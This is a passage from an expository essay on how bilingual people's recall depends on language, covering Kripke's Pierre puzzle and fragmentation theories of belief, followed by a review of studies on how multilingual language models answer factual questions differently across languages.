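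1. She understands the question, which brings her to the same concepts that its English translation would. If it is about weddings, memories of weddings from both of her languages become candidates.
2. Hearing Spanish strengthens the candidates whose record includes Spanish. In the earlier calculations, a match roughly doubled a memory's strength.
3. The candidates compete. If several fit the question about equally well, the extra strength often decides which one she recalls.
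4. She puts the answer into words, translating names or phrases where necessary.

This account can accommodate the difference between open questions and well-learned facts. It is also compatible with Norvilas's first two experiments, in which a cue in the same language didn't help. "Hammer" is already a strong cue for NAIL, and because his lists mixed the two languages, neither language was associated with a particular part of the experiment.

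If language is part of the circumstances of learning, it should also affect memory for things without words. In *Do Changes in Language Context Affect Visual Memory in Bilinguals?*, Schroeder (2019) had 70 young adults study three lists of 12 unfamiliar shapes and, after each list, draw the shapes they remembered. Before each shape, they heard "This drawing looks like this" in English or Spanish. One list used English throughout, one used Spanish, and one switched from English to Spanish and back.

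The 32 participants who didn't know Spanish remembered fewer shapes on the third list than on the first, as usually happens when similar lists interfere. The 38 who knew both languages showed no such decline and did reliably better than the others on the third list. Schroeder suggests that the change of language helped them keep the lists apart. Under the ratio rule, shapes from an earlier list would compete less if they were associated with a different language.

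Schroeder calls the evidence preliminary. The language had already changed by the second list, but the groups did not differ reliably on it, and switching language within a list didn't help. Many people in the bilingual group knew little Spanish, rating their understanding at 4.6 out of 10 on average. The other group could presumably also hear the language change, so it isn't obvious why the change didn't help them. Because the instructions for drawing were always in English, the experiment didn't test whether people remember shapes better when the original language returns.

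A two-store account also predicts that people will favour memories from the language of the question, but it differs on whether memories from the other language compete with them. Suppose a woman has been to one wedding where everyone spoke Spanish and one where everyone spoke English. Let each memory have a strength of 1, or 2 if its language matches the question. If someone asks her in Spanish to describe a wedding and she has a single shared store, her chance of recalling the Spanish one is 2/3. After three more English-speaking weddings, that chance falls to 2/6. If she searched only a Spanish store, the extra English weddings would make no difference.

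Norvilas found something like this competition in the order in which people recalled words. When they began with several words in one language, they recalled fewer in the other. Memories competing in a shared store could produce this pattern, but so could separate stores, if people searched one first and then ran out of time. A better test would measure recall of one Spanish memory after adding different numbers of English ones.

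The interviews with Russian immigrants are hard to reconcile with strictly separate stores. Even with English cue words in an English interview, students recalled more Russian memories than English ones. If people can retrieve memories from the other language's store more often than from the one they are using, a two-store account leads to nearly the same predictions as a shared-store account. Slower recall after a change of language wouldn't settle the question either, because the delay could come from translation between two stores or from a cue that gives less support to a memory in a shared store.

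## When one person counts as one knower

Whether a person has unified knowledge depends less on how many memory stores she has than on what she can do with the things she remembers. Someone with two stores could still have unified knowledge if information passed easily between them, while someone with a single store could lack it if much of that store was inaccessible in one of her languages.

### Different answers, silence and contradiction

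One person's answers in two languages can differ in three ways:

- Both answers are correct. The woman in Chicago names Lake Michigan in English and Qinghai Lake in Mandarin.
- She answers in one language and draws a blank in the other. The author from Moldova can give a childhood phone number in Romanian but struggles to do so in English.
- Her answers contradict each other. Suppose a woman learned at school in Romania that there are nine planets, and years later read in English that astronomers no longer count Pluto. If she still says "nine" in Romanian but "eight" in English, one of her answers is out of date.

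If a bilingual person lists different lakes in each of her languages, and both lists are correct, that is no reason to doubt that her knowledge is unified. Even if she could recall everything she knew in either language, she would still have to name some lakes first. People who speak only English may also name different lakes on different days. The difference would count against unified knowledge only if she couldn't say in English whether Qinghai is a lake.

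A bilingual person's silence is harder to interpret. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) imagines Lucille, who hesitates and says she doesn't know when asked to name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but says "Yes, of course" when asked whether the name was Gretl. Both questions require the same information, but only the second makes it accessible to her. Similarly, a bilingual person who can't recall a fact when asked in English may still recognise it in English or reach it through her other language. Her silence would challenge the idea that her knowledge is unified if nothing said in English could ever help her recall or use the fact.

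Contradictions are the most direct threat to counting a bilingual person as one knower. No single view about the planets would explain both of the woman's answers, so the view she acts on depends on the language she is speaking. If she helps her daughter with homework in English and her nephew in Romanian, she will teach them different things. How serious this is depends on what she does when she notices both answers. If she sees at once that "nine" is out of date, she only needed a reminder. If she kept giving both answers and saw no need to choose, it would be hard to credit her with one body of knowledge about the planets.

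### An old flat number

Marian mentions a bilingual woman who had lived in the United States for over a decade. When someone asked her in her native language for her apartment number, she gave the number of her apartment in her native country. She quickly corrected herself and explained that the wording of the question had made the old number pop into her mind.

Her correction makes it very unlikely that she believed a different thing about her address in each language. She remembered both numbers, knew which flat each belonged to, and rejected the wrong one without switching to English or being told the right one. A researcher who recorded only her first answer, which contradicts the one she would presumably have given in English, might think she held two conflicting beliefs.

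The ratio rule can explain the slip. Hearing her native language made a number she had used in that language for years easier to recall, so it came to mind first. But the rule doesn't cover her next step, checking the number against her knowledge of where she now lived.

Marian offers the story only as an anecdote, so we can't infer from it how often people catch such slips. The woman may also have briefly thought the question was about her old home. In that case she corrected a misunderstanding and never had the wrong number in mind for her current flat.

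### Pierre and the two names for London

Some contradictions cannot be resolved by reflection alone. *A Puzzle About Belief* (Kripke, 1979) gives the well-known example of Pierre, a Frenchman who says one thing about London in French and the opposite in English. The puzzle relies on two principles that people normally use without stating them.

According to the principle of disquotation, if a normal English speaker sincerely assents to "London is pretty" after reflection, she believes that London is pretty. A normal speaker uses the words in the standard way. Requiring sincerity excludes lying and acting, and requiring reflection excludes slips and momentary confusion. The principle doesn't imply that the woman with two flat numbers believed she lived at her old address, because she withdrew that answer as soon as she thought about it. Kripke assumes that the same principle, stated in French,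 holds for French speakers.

According to the principle of translation, if a sentence is true in one language, any translation of it into another language is also true. Kripke grants that translators sometimes have aims other than preserving content. But a translation that means the same as the original can't turn a truth into a falsehood.

Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, reprints the story. Pierre grows up in France, speaks only French and hears about a beautiful city called Londres. Later he moves to an unattractive part of London, where none of his neighbours know French, and picks up English by talking to them. He learns to call the city "London" and finds it ugly. He keeps his old opinion of Londres because he assumes that it is a different city. The puzzle follows in five steps:

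1. Pierre, a normal French speaker, sincerely assents to "Londres est jolie" after reflection.
2. By the French principle of disquotation, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By the principle of translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre, who is now a normal English speaker too, sincerely assents to "London is not pretty" after reflection.
5. By the English principle of disquotation, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

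Steps 3 and 5 give Pierre contradictory beliefs. But he could be a leading logician who would never accept a contradiction, and he still couldn't learn from logic alone that Londres and London are the same place. In Kripke's words, "He lacks information, not logical acumen." It therefore seems wrong to accuse him of inconsistency.

Kripke also states a stronger principle, under which a speaker who isn't hiding anything believes something if and only if she is disposed to assent to it. The teaching handout *Kripke's puzzle about belief* applies this to Pierre. He does not assent to "London is pretty", so he does not believe that London is pretty, although according to step 3 he does. The people reporting Pierre's beliefs then contradict themselves, whatever Pierre thinks.

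It is hard to deny that Pierre holds each belief. Before he left France, he believed that London was pretty, and nothing he has learned since has changed his mind about the city he had heard of. He also uses the word "London" exactly as his neighbours do, and nobody would hesitate to say that the neighbours believe London is not pretty.

The puzzle doesn't depend on Pierre being bilingual. Nagasawa (2008) points out in *A Solution to Kripke's Puzzle* that Kripke's Paderewski example raises the puzzle without the principle of translation. In it, Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and later of a Polish statesman called Paderewski, and doesn't realise they are the same man. He doubts that politicians can be musical, so he both agrees and disagrees with the English sentence "Paderewski had musical talent", depending on which man he thinks it is about.

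### Replies to the puzzle

Lewis accepts that Pierre believes London is pretty, that he believes London is not pretty, and that he is consistent. He denies that the words after "believes that" always give the exact content of a belief. He imagines a world in which London has decayed into slums, while Bristol has become beautiful and been given a new name, which the French translate as "Londres". Pierre's beliefs fit this world perfectly, yet London is not pretty there. On Lewis's view, Pierre believes one thing about the city he heard of in France and another about the city he lives in, and the two are compatible. Lewis admits that he has no complete account of what belief reports mean.

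Other philosophers object to how Kripke gets from Pierre's words to his beliefs. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that nobody has a principled justification for ascribing either belief to Pierre. *Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs* says we can translate his French sentence as "London is pretty" without reporting his belief in those words, because people usually express their beliefs only roughly. Pierre may have meant only the parts of London he had seen in pictures. That would remove the conflict from some versions of the story, but Kripke could specify that he meant the whole city.

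Followers of Gottlob Frege would say that the two names have different senses for Pierre, because he associates different descriptions with them. Kripke doubts that this explanation works in general. Many people could describe Cicero only as "a famous Roman orator" and would say the same of Tully, another name for him. Such a person could still believe that Cicero was bald and Tully was not.

These replies differ on how to report Pierre's beliefs, but his state of mind is fairly clear. His picture of the world is consistent, but it contains two cities where there is really one. He can describe both cities in both languages. He could tell his English neighbours about a beautiful place called Londres and write home in French about the ugly city he lives in. The only thing he doesn't know, in either language, is that the two names belong to the same city.

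Bilingual people in memory studies usually know which names in their two languages refer to the same thing. A Mandarin speaker who names Qinghai Lake in one language can give its name in the other, so if she gave contradictory answers about it, she could tell that both were about the same lake. Fluent bilinguals can still be in Pierre's position with particular names. Someone who learned in Mandarin about the fighting at Lugouqiao in 1937 might read about the Marco Polo Bridge in an English book without realising it is the same bridge.

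### Four accounts of belief

On one account, a person believes something if she has stored a representation of it that she can use in thinking and acting. Knowledge also requires truth, among other things, but a person must at least have stored her address to know it. The woman who gave the wrong flat number had stored both numbers, so she knew the right one all along. Pierre has stored two representations of London but no connection between them.

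This account fits the way psychologists distinguish available from accessible memories. Its main difficulty is that people seem to know things they have never stored separately. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people have to think about it, although they know how to spell "dreamt" and would say they already knew that it ends that way. They probably never stored that fact separately. A defender can answer that they stored the spelling and worked out the ending from it. But people can work out a great deal from what they have stored, sometimes only after years of effort, so the defender also has to explain which of these conclusions they already believe. That depends on what they can do with the stored material.

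As Elga and Rayo explain, Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that ordinary people regard as characteristic of that belief. The woman presumably goes home to the right door and gives the right number to delivery drivers, so on this view a single slip hardly matters. Schwitzgebel says that someone who shows only part of the pattern is in a state of in-between belief. His example is Juliet, who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions are systematically racist. He could say the same of Pierre, who would recommend "Londres" to a French tourist but warn an English friend against "London".

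The label "in-between" can apply equally to two people who would behave differently in the same situations. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man without a beard. They also imagine a second witness who does the reverse. Both are in between believing and not believing that the criminal had a beard. Schwitzgebel could distinguish them by listing their dispositions in more detail. A more serious objection is that such a list doesn't explain anything. The woman gives the right number because of something in her memory, and her disposition to give it is what needs explaining.

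Donald Davidson argued that what a person believes depends on how an interpreter could best make sense of everything she says and does, assuming she is mostly consistent and mostly right. Daniel Dennett similarly argued that if we can reliably predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, then it has those beliefs. An interpreter who heard the woman correct herself would treat the old number as a slip. The same interpreter would conclude that Pierre believes there are two cities, since this makes sense of what he says in both French and English. Nagasawa draws on Davidson's doubts about disquotation in his answer to Kripke.

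The philosopher Ned Block raised an objection to accounts of belief based only on behaviour. He imagined a machine with a stored list of sensible replies to every possible conversation of a certain length. An interpreter would credit the machine with beliefs, although it only looked up replies that people had written in advance. Nobody could build such a machine, because the list would be far too long. But the example suggests that whether someone or something has beliefs depends partly on how it produces its answers.

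Fragmentation, the fourth account, allows one person to have several bodies of belief that guide her in different circumstances. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis used himself as an example. He had once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis concluded that his beliefs had formed overlapping fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. He had never believed all three claims together, because no single fragment contained them all. Once he had put the fragments together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest.

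Egan, borrowing an image from Seth Yalcin, compares a fragmented mind to an atlas. A person uses different maps at different times, so a theory has to specify which map she uses when. She may even use two at once. In an example Egan adapts from Robert Stalnaker, a man plays expert chess while giving his friends sincere but terrible advice about their own games.

Elga and Rayo describe this with an access table, which lists the information a person can immediately use in each condition. Their character Jack can say at once that his neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but he can't say who lives in 23-H. The following table covers the three people discussed here. The entries about the planets and about what the woman with two flats would say in English are assumptions.

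| Person | Condition | Information she or he can use |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with two flats | Native language, at first | The old number |
| Woman with two flats | Native language, a moment later | The current number |
| Woman with two flats | English | The current number |
| Woman who learned about planets twice | Romanian | There are nine planets |
| Woman who learned about planets twice | English | There are eight planets |
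| Pierre | Either language | Londres is pretty and London is not |

The woman with two flats had split beliefs only for a moment. The woman who learned about the planets twice has a separate fragment for each language, at least until she notices. Pierre needs only one row, because a single consistent map can show both of his cities. Lewis's story about Bristol describes such a map.

The table also shows what critics of fragmentation worry about. By giving "at first" and "a moment later" separate rows, we could fit the woman's behaviour exactly, but we could fit any behaviour this way, and the table would only restate what people do. Elga and Rayo therefore want conditions fine enough to cover most of a person's behaviour but coarse enough to reveal a pattern.

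One row for each language doesn't fit the interviews with Russian immigrants, though it would be coarse enough. In both of Marian's experiments, students interviewed in English still recalled many events from Russian-speaking times. Language changed the odds of recall, so the rows would have to contain probabilities. Fragmentation may also be the wrong explanation. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts it with the view that limited access results from how people process representations. If that view is right, a person could have one undivided set of beliefs and still fail to find the one she needs in time.

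People with fragmented beliefs can still know things. According to Elga and Rayo, Lewis tentatively suggested in 1996 that a person knows something if any one of her compartments knows it. By that rule, the author from Moldova knows the phone number even when unable to give it in English. Elga and Rayo reject the corresponding rule for belief. They would say a fragmented person has a belief only if she shows enough of the behaviour that usually goes with it.

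### What a single knower can do

All four accounts are consistent with the woman having known her flat number, although they explain it differently. The cases suggest four abilities that make it reasonable to call a bilingual person one knower.

1. She can translate what she recalls. If a fact comes to her in Mandarin, she can state it in English, so that people who ask in English can learn it from her too.
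2. She can notice conflicts and repair them. Lewis did this with his map of Princeton, and the woman did it with her flat number. Pierre can't, because he doesn't know that his two opinions are about the same city.
3. She can use the information in what she does. If her husband tells her in Romanian that the milk has gone off, she shouldn't pour it into her coffee just because a guest is speaking English.
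4. She can recover a fact when she gets a better cue. Lucille recognises the name Gretl, and the author from Moldova can go back to Romanian for the phone number.

Nobody exercises these abilities perfectly. Egan tells of a friend who was watching a film when the power went out and went upstairs to check email on the computer. The mistake was obvious once the computer failed to start. The friend already knew the relevant facts about electricity but had failed to use them. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga argue that rational people must often think in ways that make their minds more unified, but don't have to know everything that follows from their beliefs. A person can therefore have occasional conflicts and still count as one knower, provided they can usually resolve them.

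Elga and Rayo also describe a split-brain patient who sees a chicken in his left visual field and a shovel in his right. When asked what he sees, he says "A shovel", but when asked to hand over a toy like the thing he sees, he hands over the toy chicken. He has one body, but what he can say doesn't match what he can act on. People who treat a bilingual person as a single knower may be relying partly on her having one body and one life. That alone doesn't establish that her knowledge is unified, so the four abilities need evidence of their own.

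### What the memory studies tested

The memory studies provide the most evidence about translation, although they were designed for a different purpose. Marian's students had to tell each story entirely in the language of the interview. Across her two experiments, they told 164 stories in English about events from Russian-speaking times and 53 in Russian about events from English-speaking times. The Mandarin speakers who were asked general-knowledge questions also often answered in English with facts they had learned in Mandarin. These people could evidently put their memories into either language. Marian didn't check how much her students lost in translation, which would have required them to tell the same story in both languages.

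Most experiments on whether a better cue can recover a memory have stayed within one language. Tulving and Pearlstone's students remembered more words from the same list once they saw the category names. The arithmetic studies come closest to a test across languages, because students practised problems in French or German and then took tests in both. But their main results compare average scores, which don't show whether a student who missed a particular problem in French could then solve it in German. The child who recovered his French song among French speakers is a clearer case, but it is another of Marian's anecdotes.

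None of these studies tested whether people resolve conflicts between the answers they give in different languages, and most could not have detected such conflicts. Marian's students never heard the same cue word in both languages, and the Mandarin speakers heard each general-knowledge question in only one language. The same participant might have said that Japan first attacked at Lugouqiao if she heard the question in Mandarin, and at Pearl Harbor if she heard it in English. The researchers could compare how often people gave each answer, but they never asked one person to explain giving both.

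The studies also didn't test whether people act on the information, because participants only talked, wrote or chose answers. Presumably they do, since immigrants who speak their first language at home and English at work can usually find their way home. But everyday tasks like this involve well-practised facts and many other cues, so they provide little evidence about half-forgotten facts.

Repair would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could find facts that people had learned in one language and later had to update in the other, such as the number of planets, and ask about each fact in both languages a week apart. They could then show people any conflicting answers, see whether they settled on one, and check a month later whether they still gave that answer in both languages.

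## How the answers of multilingual models vary with language

Most tests of language-dependent answers in models use questions with one correct answer, the kind on which a change of language made the least difference to Marian and Kaushanskaya's Mandarin speakers. Models still get many of these questions right in one language and wrong in another. It is harder to tell whether this happens because models, like people, recall information better in the language in which they learned it.

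### Facts about a country in its own language

Aggarwal and colleagues asked 14 models to name the country of a given city, artist, athlete, landmark, festival or politician. They put about 800 such questions, including the one about the artist Rashed Al Shashai, to the models in each of 13 languages. They paired each language with one country, such as Arabic with Saudi Arabia, Nepali with Nepal and Swahili with Kenya. The models had between 1 and 70 billion weights, and anyone can download them.

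All 14 models made fewer mistakes when the question was in the country's own language. The table shows five of them. The last column gives the odds of a correct answer in the country's own language divided by the odds in other languages, calculated from the error rates.

| Model | Errors in the country's own language | Errors in other languages | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.4% | 9.9% | 4.5 |
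| Gemma-2-27B | 4.2% | 16.5% | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.6% | 25.8% | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1% | 47.5% | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.0% | 45.8% | 7.6 |

The ratio is between 2.8 and 7.6 for all 14 models, well above the 1.8 for balanced bilinguals who had learned invented facts. But the models' ratios probably reflect other effects besides memory.

One problem is that when a question was in a country's own language, the right answer was always that country. Suppose a model has 60 per cent of the facts, can recall them equally well in every language, and otherwise names the country where the question's language is spoken. It would get no questions wrong in the country's own language and 40 per cent wrong in the others, although its recall didn't depend on language. Error rates can't distinguish this bias from better recall, but researchers could detect it by counting how often a model wrongly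 answers "Nepal" to questions in Nepali about places in other countries.

### How often a fact appears in each language

Models may also do better in Nepali on questions about Nepal because Nepali texts mention Nepali towns more often. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, examined how much this frequency matters. They used OLMo-7B, a model whose developers published its training text and copies of the model saved during training. They tested these copies in 12 languages on 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France. For each language, they counted the training documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris".

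At the end of training, the model's chance of answering correctly rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of documents in which a fact appeared (correlation 0.93). In Russian, the model was almost always right about facts that appeared in more than 1,000 documents. It learned much of this early in training. In English, accuracy reached about 80 per cent after 209 billion tokens and hardly improved over the next 1.5 trillion.

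The correlation suggests that training text in a language helps most with questions in that language. If the model could fully use what it learned in one language when answering in another, the number of Russian documents shouldn't matter much once we knew the total across all languages. But facts that appear often in Russian probably also appear often in English, so we can't separate the effects of Russian and English text from the correlation alone.

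The exceptions show that English text does help. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the cutoff in document count that best separated the facts the model got right from those it got wrong. The model got 384 facts below this cutoff right in Catalan and 330 in Russian. Most of these facts were common in English. Many had only a few possible answers, such as which continent a country is on, so the model could have guessed some of them correctly. However, its internal representations of questions about these facts were also closer to those of their English translations than its representations of questions about rare facts it got wrong.

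Liu and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Yin and others in which models often answered questions about a country best in English, not in the country's own language. This seems to contradict Aggarwal and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of facts. Having much more training text in English could outweigh any benefit of asking in the country's own language. Models also did better in English on the Nigerian questions from *NaijaFacts*, but that doesn't resolve the disagreement. English is Nigeria's official language, so the models may well have learned the statistics from English documents.

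A model may answer a question better in English because it learned the fact in English or because it performs better in English generally. To separate these explanations, researchers need the same comparison used with bilingual people, in which the model learns a different set of facts in each of two languages and answers questions about both sets in both languages.

### Facts from only one language's Wikipedia

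A model can give the same answer in two languages without sharing knowledge between them. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza found in 2023 that earlier models often gave different answers to the same question in different languages. Much of that early research used English questions and their translations. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, object that such questions include well-known facts, which a model may have learned separately in each language. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) adds that a perfectly accurate model must be consistent. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every language is also consistent, so *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) considers only the claims that a model judges correctly in English and counts how many it also judges correctly in another language.

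To find facts that models had probably learned in only one language, Goldman and colleagues chose Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages. They wrote 384 questions about these articles and translated each into the other 11 languages. One such fact is that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. They then took the questions that each model answered correctly in the original language and calculated what percentage it also answered correctly in the others. The best of eight models, GPT-4o, scored 67 per cent, and the worst, Olmo 2 7B, scored 17 per cent. The method assumes that if no article exists in a language, the training text in that language contains little about the topic, but Goldman and colleagues didn't check the training text itself.

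These scores exaggerate the effect of language, because a model can also give different answers to the same question in the same language. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, show this mathematically. Let s be the chance that a model answers a particular question correctly, and suppose this chance is the same in every language. If we select the questions that it got right once and ask them again in another language, the expected score is

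E[s²] / E[s]

where E stands for the average over all questions. If s is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this comes to (1/3) / (1/2), or 67 per cent. A model with no language gap could therefore score as low as GPT-4o did. Tulving's students similarly recalled only about half of the words on all three tests, although nothing about the tests had changed. But if a model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong, the expected score is 100 per cent. Most models probably lie somewhere in between, so part of the gap may be real.

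To correct for this, Bajpai and colleagues asked each question ten times in each language and fitted a line through the results. On the *ECLeKTic* questions, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS both had a slope of about 0.82. According to this line, a question that a model always gets right in the original language is answered correctly about 82 per cent of the time in the others. The larger version had scored better on Goldman and colleagues' measure (61 against 53.5), but only because it answered more questions reliably in the original language. The slope still slightly exaggerates the gap, because ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model gets a question right in the original language. If those rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model without any gap would have a slope of about 0.95.

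Bajpai and colleagues studied 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, and conclude that models have clearly improved over time at carrying abilities from one language into others. The researchers consider the problem nearly solved on one set of maths problems and one set of multiple-choice exam questions. Neither set depends as heavily as *ECLeKTic* on facts that appear in only one language.

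### Different answers or less reliable ones

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, studied the kinds of mistakes models make on such questions. Asked in Hindi when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 1992. In other languages it gave various years spread around 1992. If the model could use this fact only in Hindi, one might expect its guesses in a language such as Hebrew to have little to do with the right year.

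They explain this with a formula that has the same form as the ratio rule, except that changing the language raises all the strengths to some power below 1, which makes them more equal. Suppose that in Hindi the right answer has a strength of 9 and a wrong one has a strength of 1, so the model is right 90 per cent of the time. If asking in Hebrew raises both strengths to the power of one half, they become 3 and 1, and the model is right 75 per cent of the time. The right answer is still the most likely one, but in people the language of a question seems to strengthen some memories over others, so the most likely answer can change.

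If this account is right, combining several answers should make a model's responses more similar across languages. Piratla and colleagues found that it did when they drew ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5. For about 90 per cent of the *ECLeKTic* questions, the combined answers in the original language and in the others differed no more than correct answers with different wording do. Answers also agreed more across languages when a model was more confident in the original language. Similarly, people's recall of well-learned facts depends little on the language of the question.

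The 90 per cent figure is less convincing than it looks because the researchers averaged the answers from the other 11 languages before comparing them with the original. A mistake only in Hebrew could go unnoticed in that average. A model could also get close to 1992 by guessing a plausible date for a modern Indian organisation.

Goldman and colleagues' experiment with hints provides separate evidence that models have some of the facts they fail to give. The researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of information about where to find each answer.

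| Added to the question | Correct in another language, of those correct in the original |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 64% |
| The name of the original language | 70% |
| The title of the article as well | 76% |
| The article text in the original language | 96% |

In the last row the model only had to read the answer, but in the other rows it had to recall it. The hints worked much as the category names did for Tulving and Pearlstone's students, which suggests that some of the facts were available but not accessible. But hints also make guessing easier. Goldman and colleagues' figures imply that accuracy in the original language rose too, from about 55 per cent without hints to 63 per cent with the language and title as hints, so part of the benefit was not specific to questions in another language.

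These results suggest that models have a limited counterpart of encoding specificity. They answer more reliably in the language in which they probably learned a fact. But this advantage may come from greater confidence in the same answer, and none of these studies controlled for how often each fact appeared in the model's training data.

### When there is more than one answer

The language of a question affects people much more when they can choose between answers. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, found a similar difference in models, although the study tested how models use documents in the prompt, not what they recall. The researchers chose facts dating from after each model's training, taken from the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali Wikipedias. For every fact, they gave the model the article it came from and the English article on the same subject, then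 asked the same question in English or in the other language.

At first, the English article didn't contain the fact, so there was only one answer to find. The five closed models (whose developers keep the weights private), including GPT-5.5, did about equally well in both languages. Three smaller open models did 12 to 18 percentage points better when the question was in the language of the article with the answer. The researchers then added a conflicting version of the fact to the English article, and all eight models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original answer 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that answer's language.

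Swapping the two versions reversed the effect, so it did not come from a general preference for either language. After the swap, GPT-5.5 gave the English article's answer to 77 per cent of the English questions but 20 per cent of those in the other language. If all its remaining responses followed the other article, the ratio rule implies that having the article and question in the same language multiplied an answer's strength by about 3.6. The factor was 1.6 for the Mandarin speakers' two-answer questions.

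The model had one article in each language, so the effect can't come from seeing the fact more often in one language. But the task is more like an open-book exam than a memory test. Also, one of the two answers was false, whereas Mao and the Statue of Liberty were both correct answers to the question about the statue.

There is less evidence about what models have stored. Manev asked four models, including Llama 4 Maverick, about public figures with two nationalities and found that the distribution of their answers varied with the language. The question sets from Aggarwal and Goldman don't include questions like "Name four lakes", so they can't show whether the effect is larger when a question has several possible answers. That would be easy to test by asking a model for lakes hundreds of times in each language and counting its answers.

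Questions about attitudes have no single correct answer. In *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave psychological questionnaires to GPT and to the Chinese model ERNIE in both Chinese and English. The answers in Chinese emphasized people's ties to others and the context of events more, while those in English were more individualistic and analytic. This resembles cultural frame switching in bilingual people. However, a model may simply reproduce the attitudes that are more common in the Chinese or English texts it learned from, without having anything like a sense of belonging to two cultures.

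### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

When balanced bilinguals forgot invented facts after a change of language, about three quarters of the loss came from questions they left unanswered. The same share can't be calculated for models from the error rates of Aggarwal and colleagues or the scores of Goldman and colleagues, because both record only whether an answer was correct. A model that says it doesn't know where Dijon is gets the same mark as one that names the wrong country.

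The examples suggest that models often give a wrong answer where a person might give none. Llama-3-70B did so with Dijon, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the founding date of Kreeda Bharti. But a few examples can't show how common this is. How often a model outputs "I don't know" also depends on its training and the instructions in the prompt, so the proportion of wrong answers to refusals could change without any change in what the model has stored. People's willingness to guess also varies, but researchers can compare the same person under the same instructions in two languages. They could do the same with a model, scoring wrong answers and refusals separately.

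### The language of the question and the language around it

In Marian's second experiment, a single English word made English memories more likely even when the rest of the interview was in Russian. Piratla and colleagues tried something similar with Gemini 2.0 models on the *ECLeKTic* questions, keeping the question in one language but writing the names in it as they appear in the original language. This removed 60 to 70 per cent of the drop in accuracy that came from changing the language.

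The names therefore had a larger effect than the rest of the question, whereas in Marian's experiment the interview language seemed to matter more than the cue word. But the names probably worked differently from her cue words. Her students understood "snow" in both languages, while a model may fail to recognise a name in an unfamiliar spelling, as Llama-3-70B did with Dijon in Hindi. A person would also struggle to answer a question about a city if she didn't recognise its name.

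Names that only suggest another culture make little difference to how accurately models recall facts. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, asked nine models indirect questions. In one, someone travels to a country on business and has to fill in official forms, and the model must say which language to use. When the researchers replaced English names for the traveller with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones in Latin letters, accuracy typically changed by no more than about one percentage point. The traveller's name had no bearing on the correct answer, so the comparison tests whether a hint of another culture disturbs recall.

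Neither experiment varied the language of the earlier conversation separately from the language of the final question. To match Marian's design, researchers could chat with a model in Hindi for several turns and then ask a question in English, or the reverse. They should include questions with several correct answers, because people's answers to such questions depend most on language.

### Strong and weak languages

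Aggarwal and colleagues sorted their 13 languages by how much training text is available. The next table gives the average error rates of all 14 models.

| Language of the question | Errors about the language's own country | Errors about other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Much text (English, Chinese, French, Japanese) | 3.8% | 29.8% |
| Moderate amount (Hindi, Russian, Arabic, Greek) | 26.7% | 50.5% |
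| Little text (Nepali, Ukrainian, Turkish, Swahili, Thai) | 29.5% | 53.9% |

Models were worse in weaker languages, as people usually are. But both figures in each row come from questions in the same languages, so a general weakness in those languages can't explain the difference between the figures. The difference is about 24 to 26 percentage points in every row, but the odds ratio is nearly 11 in the first row and about 2.8 in the other two. So whether models resemble people, among whom balanced bilinguals showed the clearest benefit of matching, depends on which measure is used. The habit of naming the home country could also affect the three groups differently.

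The results from Ki and colleagues suggest the opposite. In the three open models, the language of the question shifted the probability of an answer most in languages with less training text, such as Bengali, and least in French.

The alphabet matters as well. Goldman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Pro could answer in Indonesian every question it had answered correctly in German, but only 23.5 per cent of its correct Portuguese answers carried over to Japanese. Indonesian isn't related to German, but it uses the same alphabet, so many names look the same. Swahili and Turkish, which also use the Latin alphabet, did better in Aggarwal and colleagues' results than the amount of text in those languages would suggest. Transfer can also differ by direction. On average, 79 per cent of the correct answers in Hindi carried over to other languages, but only 60 per cent of those in other languages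 carried over to Hindi. So a model may learn a fact in a weak language and still express it well in a strong one.

### From the question to the answer inside a model

Researchers have had to infer from behaviour and brain scans whether a person's two languages share a store of concepts, but they can examine an open model's computation directly. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with 3 billion weights, using 2,862 facts in six languages. They used the logit lens, which treats the numbers at an intermediate layer as if they came from the last one and shows which word the model would produce at that point.

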